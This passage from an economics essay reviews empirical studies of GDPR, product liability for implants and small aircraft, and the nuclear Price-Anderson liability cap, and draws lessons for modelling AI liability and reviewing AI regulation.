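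Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that investors made fewer deals with European technology start-ups relative to American ones after the law took effect. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing company and found that European firms reduced their data storage by 26 percent and their processing by 15 percent, relative to similar American firms. These reductions were consistent with a 20 percent average increase in the cost of using data.

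None of these studies measures the saving that the Commission predicted. Businesses may have saved €2.3 billion on paperwork and lost more in other ways. The forecast left out firms' most important response, which was to use less data and offer fewer products. The predicted saving also came from having one law instead of many, so a weaker common law might have saved just as much. Like the EU's estimates for AI liability, the forecast was an argument for common rules but was little help in deciding how strict they should be.

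The studies don't put a value on the law's benefits, such as privacy, prevented data breaches, and people's greater control over their information. A firm that stores 26 percent less data has lost something useful, but it also has less for a thief to steal. Some of the apps that disappeared may have made money by collecting data that users would have preferred to keep private. The evidence shows that the Commission's forecast was a poor guide to the law's economic effects, but it doesn't show that Europe would have been better off without the law.

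### Liability for implants and aircraft

Changes in liability law sometimes affect one group of firms but not a similar group, so researchers can compare the two. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied such a case in medicine. A small company called Vitek made jaw implants using a polymer from DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, although it had supplied only a raw material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

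Patents for implants fell by about 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own polymer patents did not change significantly, so the suppliers' liability mainly reduced innovation by their customers.

Polymer suppliers stopped selling to implant makers because implants were a tiny market for them and the possible legal costs were much larger than the sales. In Tsoy's model of AI supply chains, by contrast, a provider that becomes liable charges a higher fee and its customers pay it. A company that provides a general-purpose AI model might instead stop serving hospitals, as the polymer suppliers stopped serving implant makers, if it became liable for their mistakes and earned little from them.

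Liability can also encourage innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after US states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue. Doctors who face lawsuits have a reason to buy safer devices, which gives inventors a reason to develop them. A modeller therefore can't use a single number from this research for liability's effect on innovation, because even the direction of the effect depends on who is liable.

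The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 largely protected manufacturers from lawsuits over small aircraft at least 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was no longer liable for it. Pilots and owners also changed their behaviour in ways that suggested more care, presumably because they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

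This supports De Chiara and colleagues' prediction that making an AI developer liable can weaken a doctor's incentive to check the AI's advice. But it doesn't show that manufacturers' liability is useless, because these aircraft were designed and built at least 18 years earlier, so the study couldn't measure how liability affects the design of new ones.

The law's effect on production is harder to isolate. American manufacturers built about 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna resumed production of small piston-engined aircraft after the law passed, but the economy was also growing, and no similar group of American manufacturers remained under the old law for comparison.

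### Nuclear power under a liability cap

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a technology whose worst accident could bankrupt its operator. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 initially capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, including government cover. Congress later made all reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any of their plants.

In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated how much the cap is worth to the industry. They used the premiums that insurers charged for smaller losses to infer the expected cost of larger ones, and put the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules then in force. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation in a comment on the paper and got about $2.3 million.

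Almost all of the relevant loss lies beyond the range that insurers had priced, so changing the extrapolation method changed the estimate tenfold. Neither estimate measures safety. The liability cap covered the whole American nuclear industry, and federal inspectors also regulated every reactor, so there were no similar reactors with unlimited liability to compare. We therefore can't learn from the history of nuclear power how much more careful an operator would have been without the cap.

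### What a model of AI liability could use

The studies of implants and aircraft suggest that an economic model of AI policy should account for suppliers refusing to serve risky customers and users becoming less careful when somebody else is liable. They also provide rough estimates of the size of these responses, which a modeller could use as a starting range for ordinary harms such as bad medical advice.

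The estimates would be much less useful for k, the effectiveness of care in the AI company example. A 36 percent fall in patents doesn't show how many accidents the lost inventions would have prevented or caused. The aircraft study does count accidents, but its estimates, like those from research on car drivers, don't describe a company that might cause a catastrophe.

### Which rules researchers review

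The rules in these reviews are not a random sample. Market-based rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation but made up eight of the 25 rules in the earlier version of Harrington and colleagues' study. Harrington and colleagues suggest they are overrepresented because permit prices make them easier to study and because economists take a special interest in a policy they have long recommended. Agencies tend to overestimate the costs of these rules, so including so many of them makes overestimates look more common than they are across all regulation.

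The sample in Fraas and colleagues' review is also uneven. Eleven of the 28 studies concern the sulphur dioxide market, because power plants report detailed data on their fuel, equipment and emissions. In four case studies of its own rules, EPA (2014) struggled to find complete information on what firms had paid for treatment technologies.

Reviews of AI rules would probably have a similar bias, because compliance costs are easier to check than prevented disasters. As with the GDPR, a government could collect good evidence of a rule's costs but very little of its benefits, then wrongly conclude that the rule did more harm than good.

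Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies decide how to review a rule when they adopt it, including which outcomes to measure and what data to collect. For an AI rule, data collection should begin before the rule takes effect. Researchers could separate the effect of cheap coal from that of the permit market because they had plant-level records from as early as 1985, ten years before the market's limits took effect. If a government began recording AI companies' safety spending only after imposing a mandate, it would not know how much of that spending the companies had already planned.
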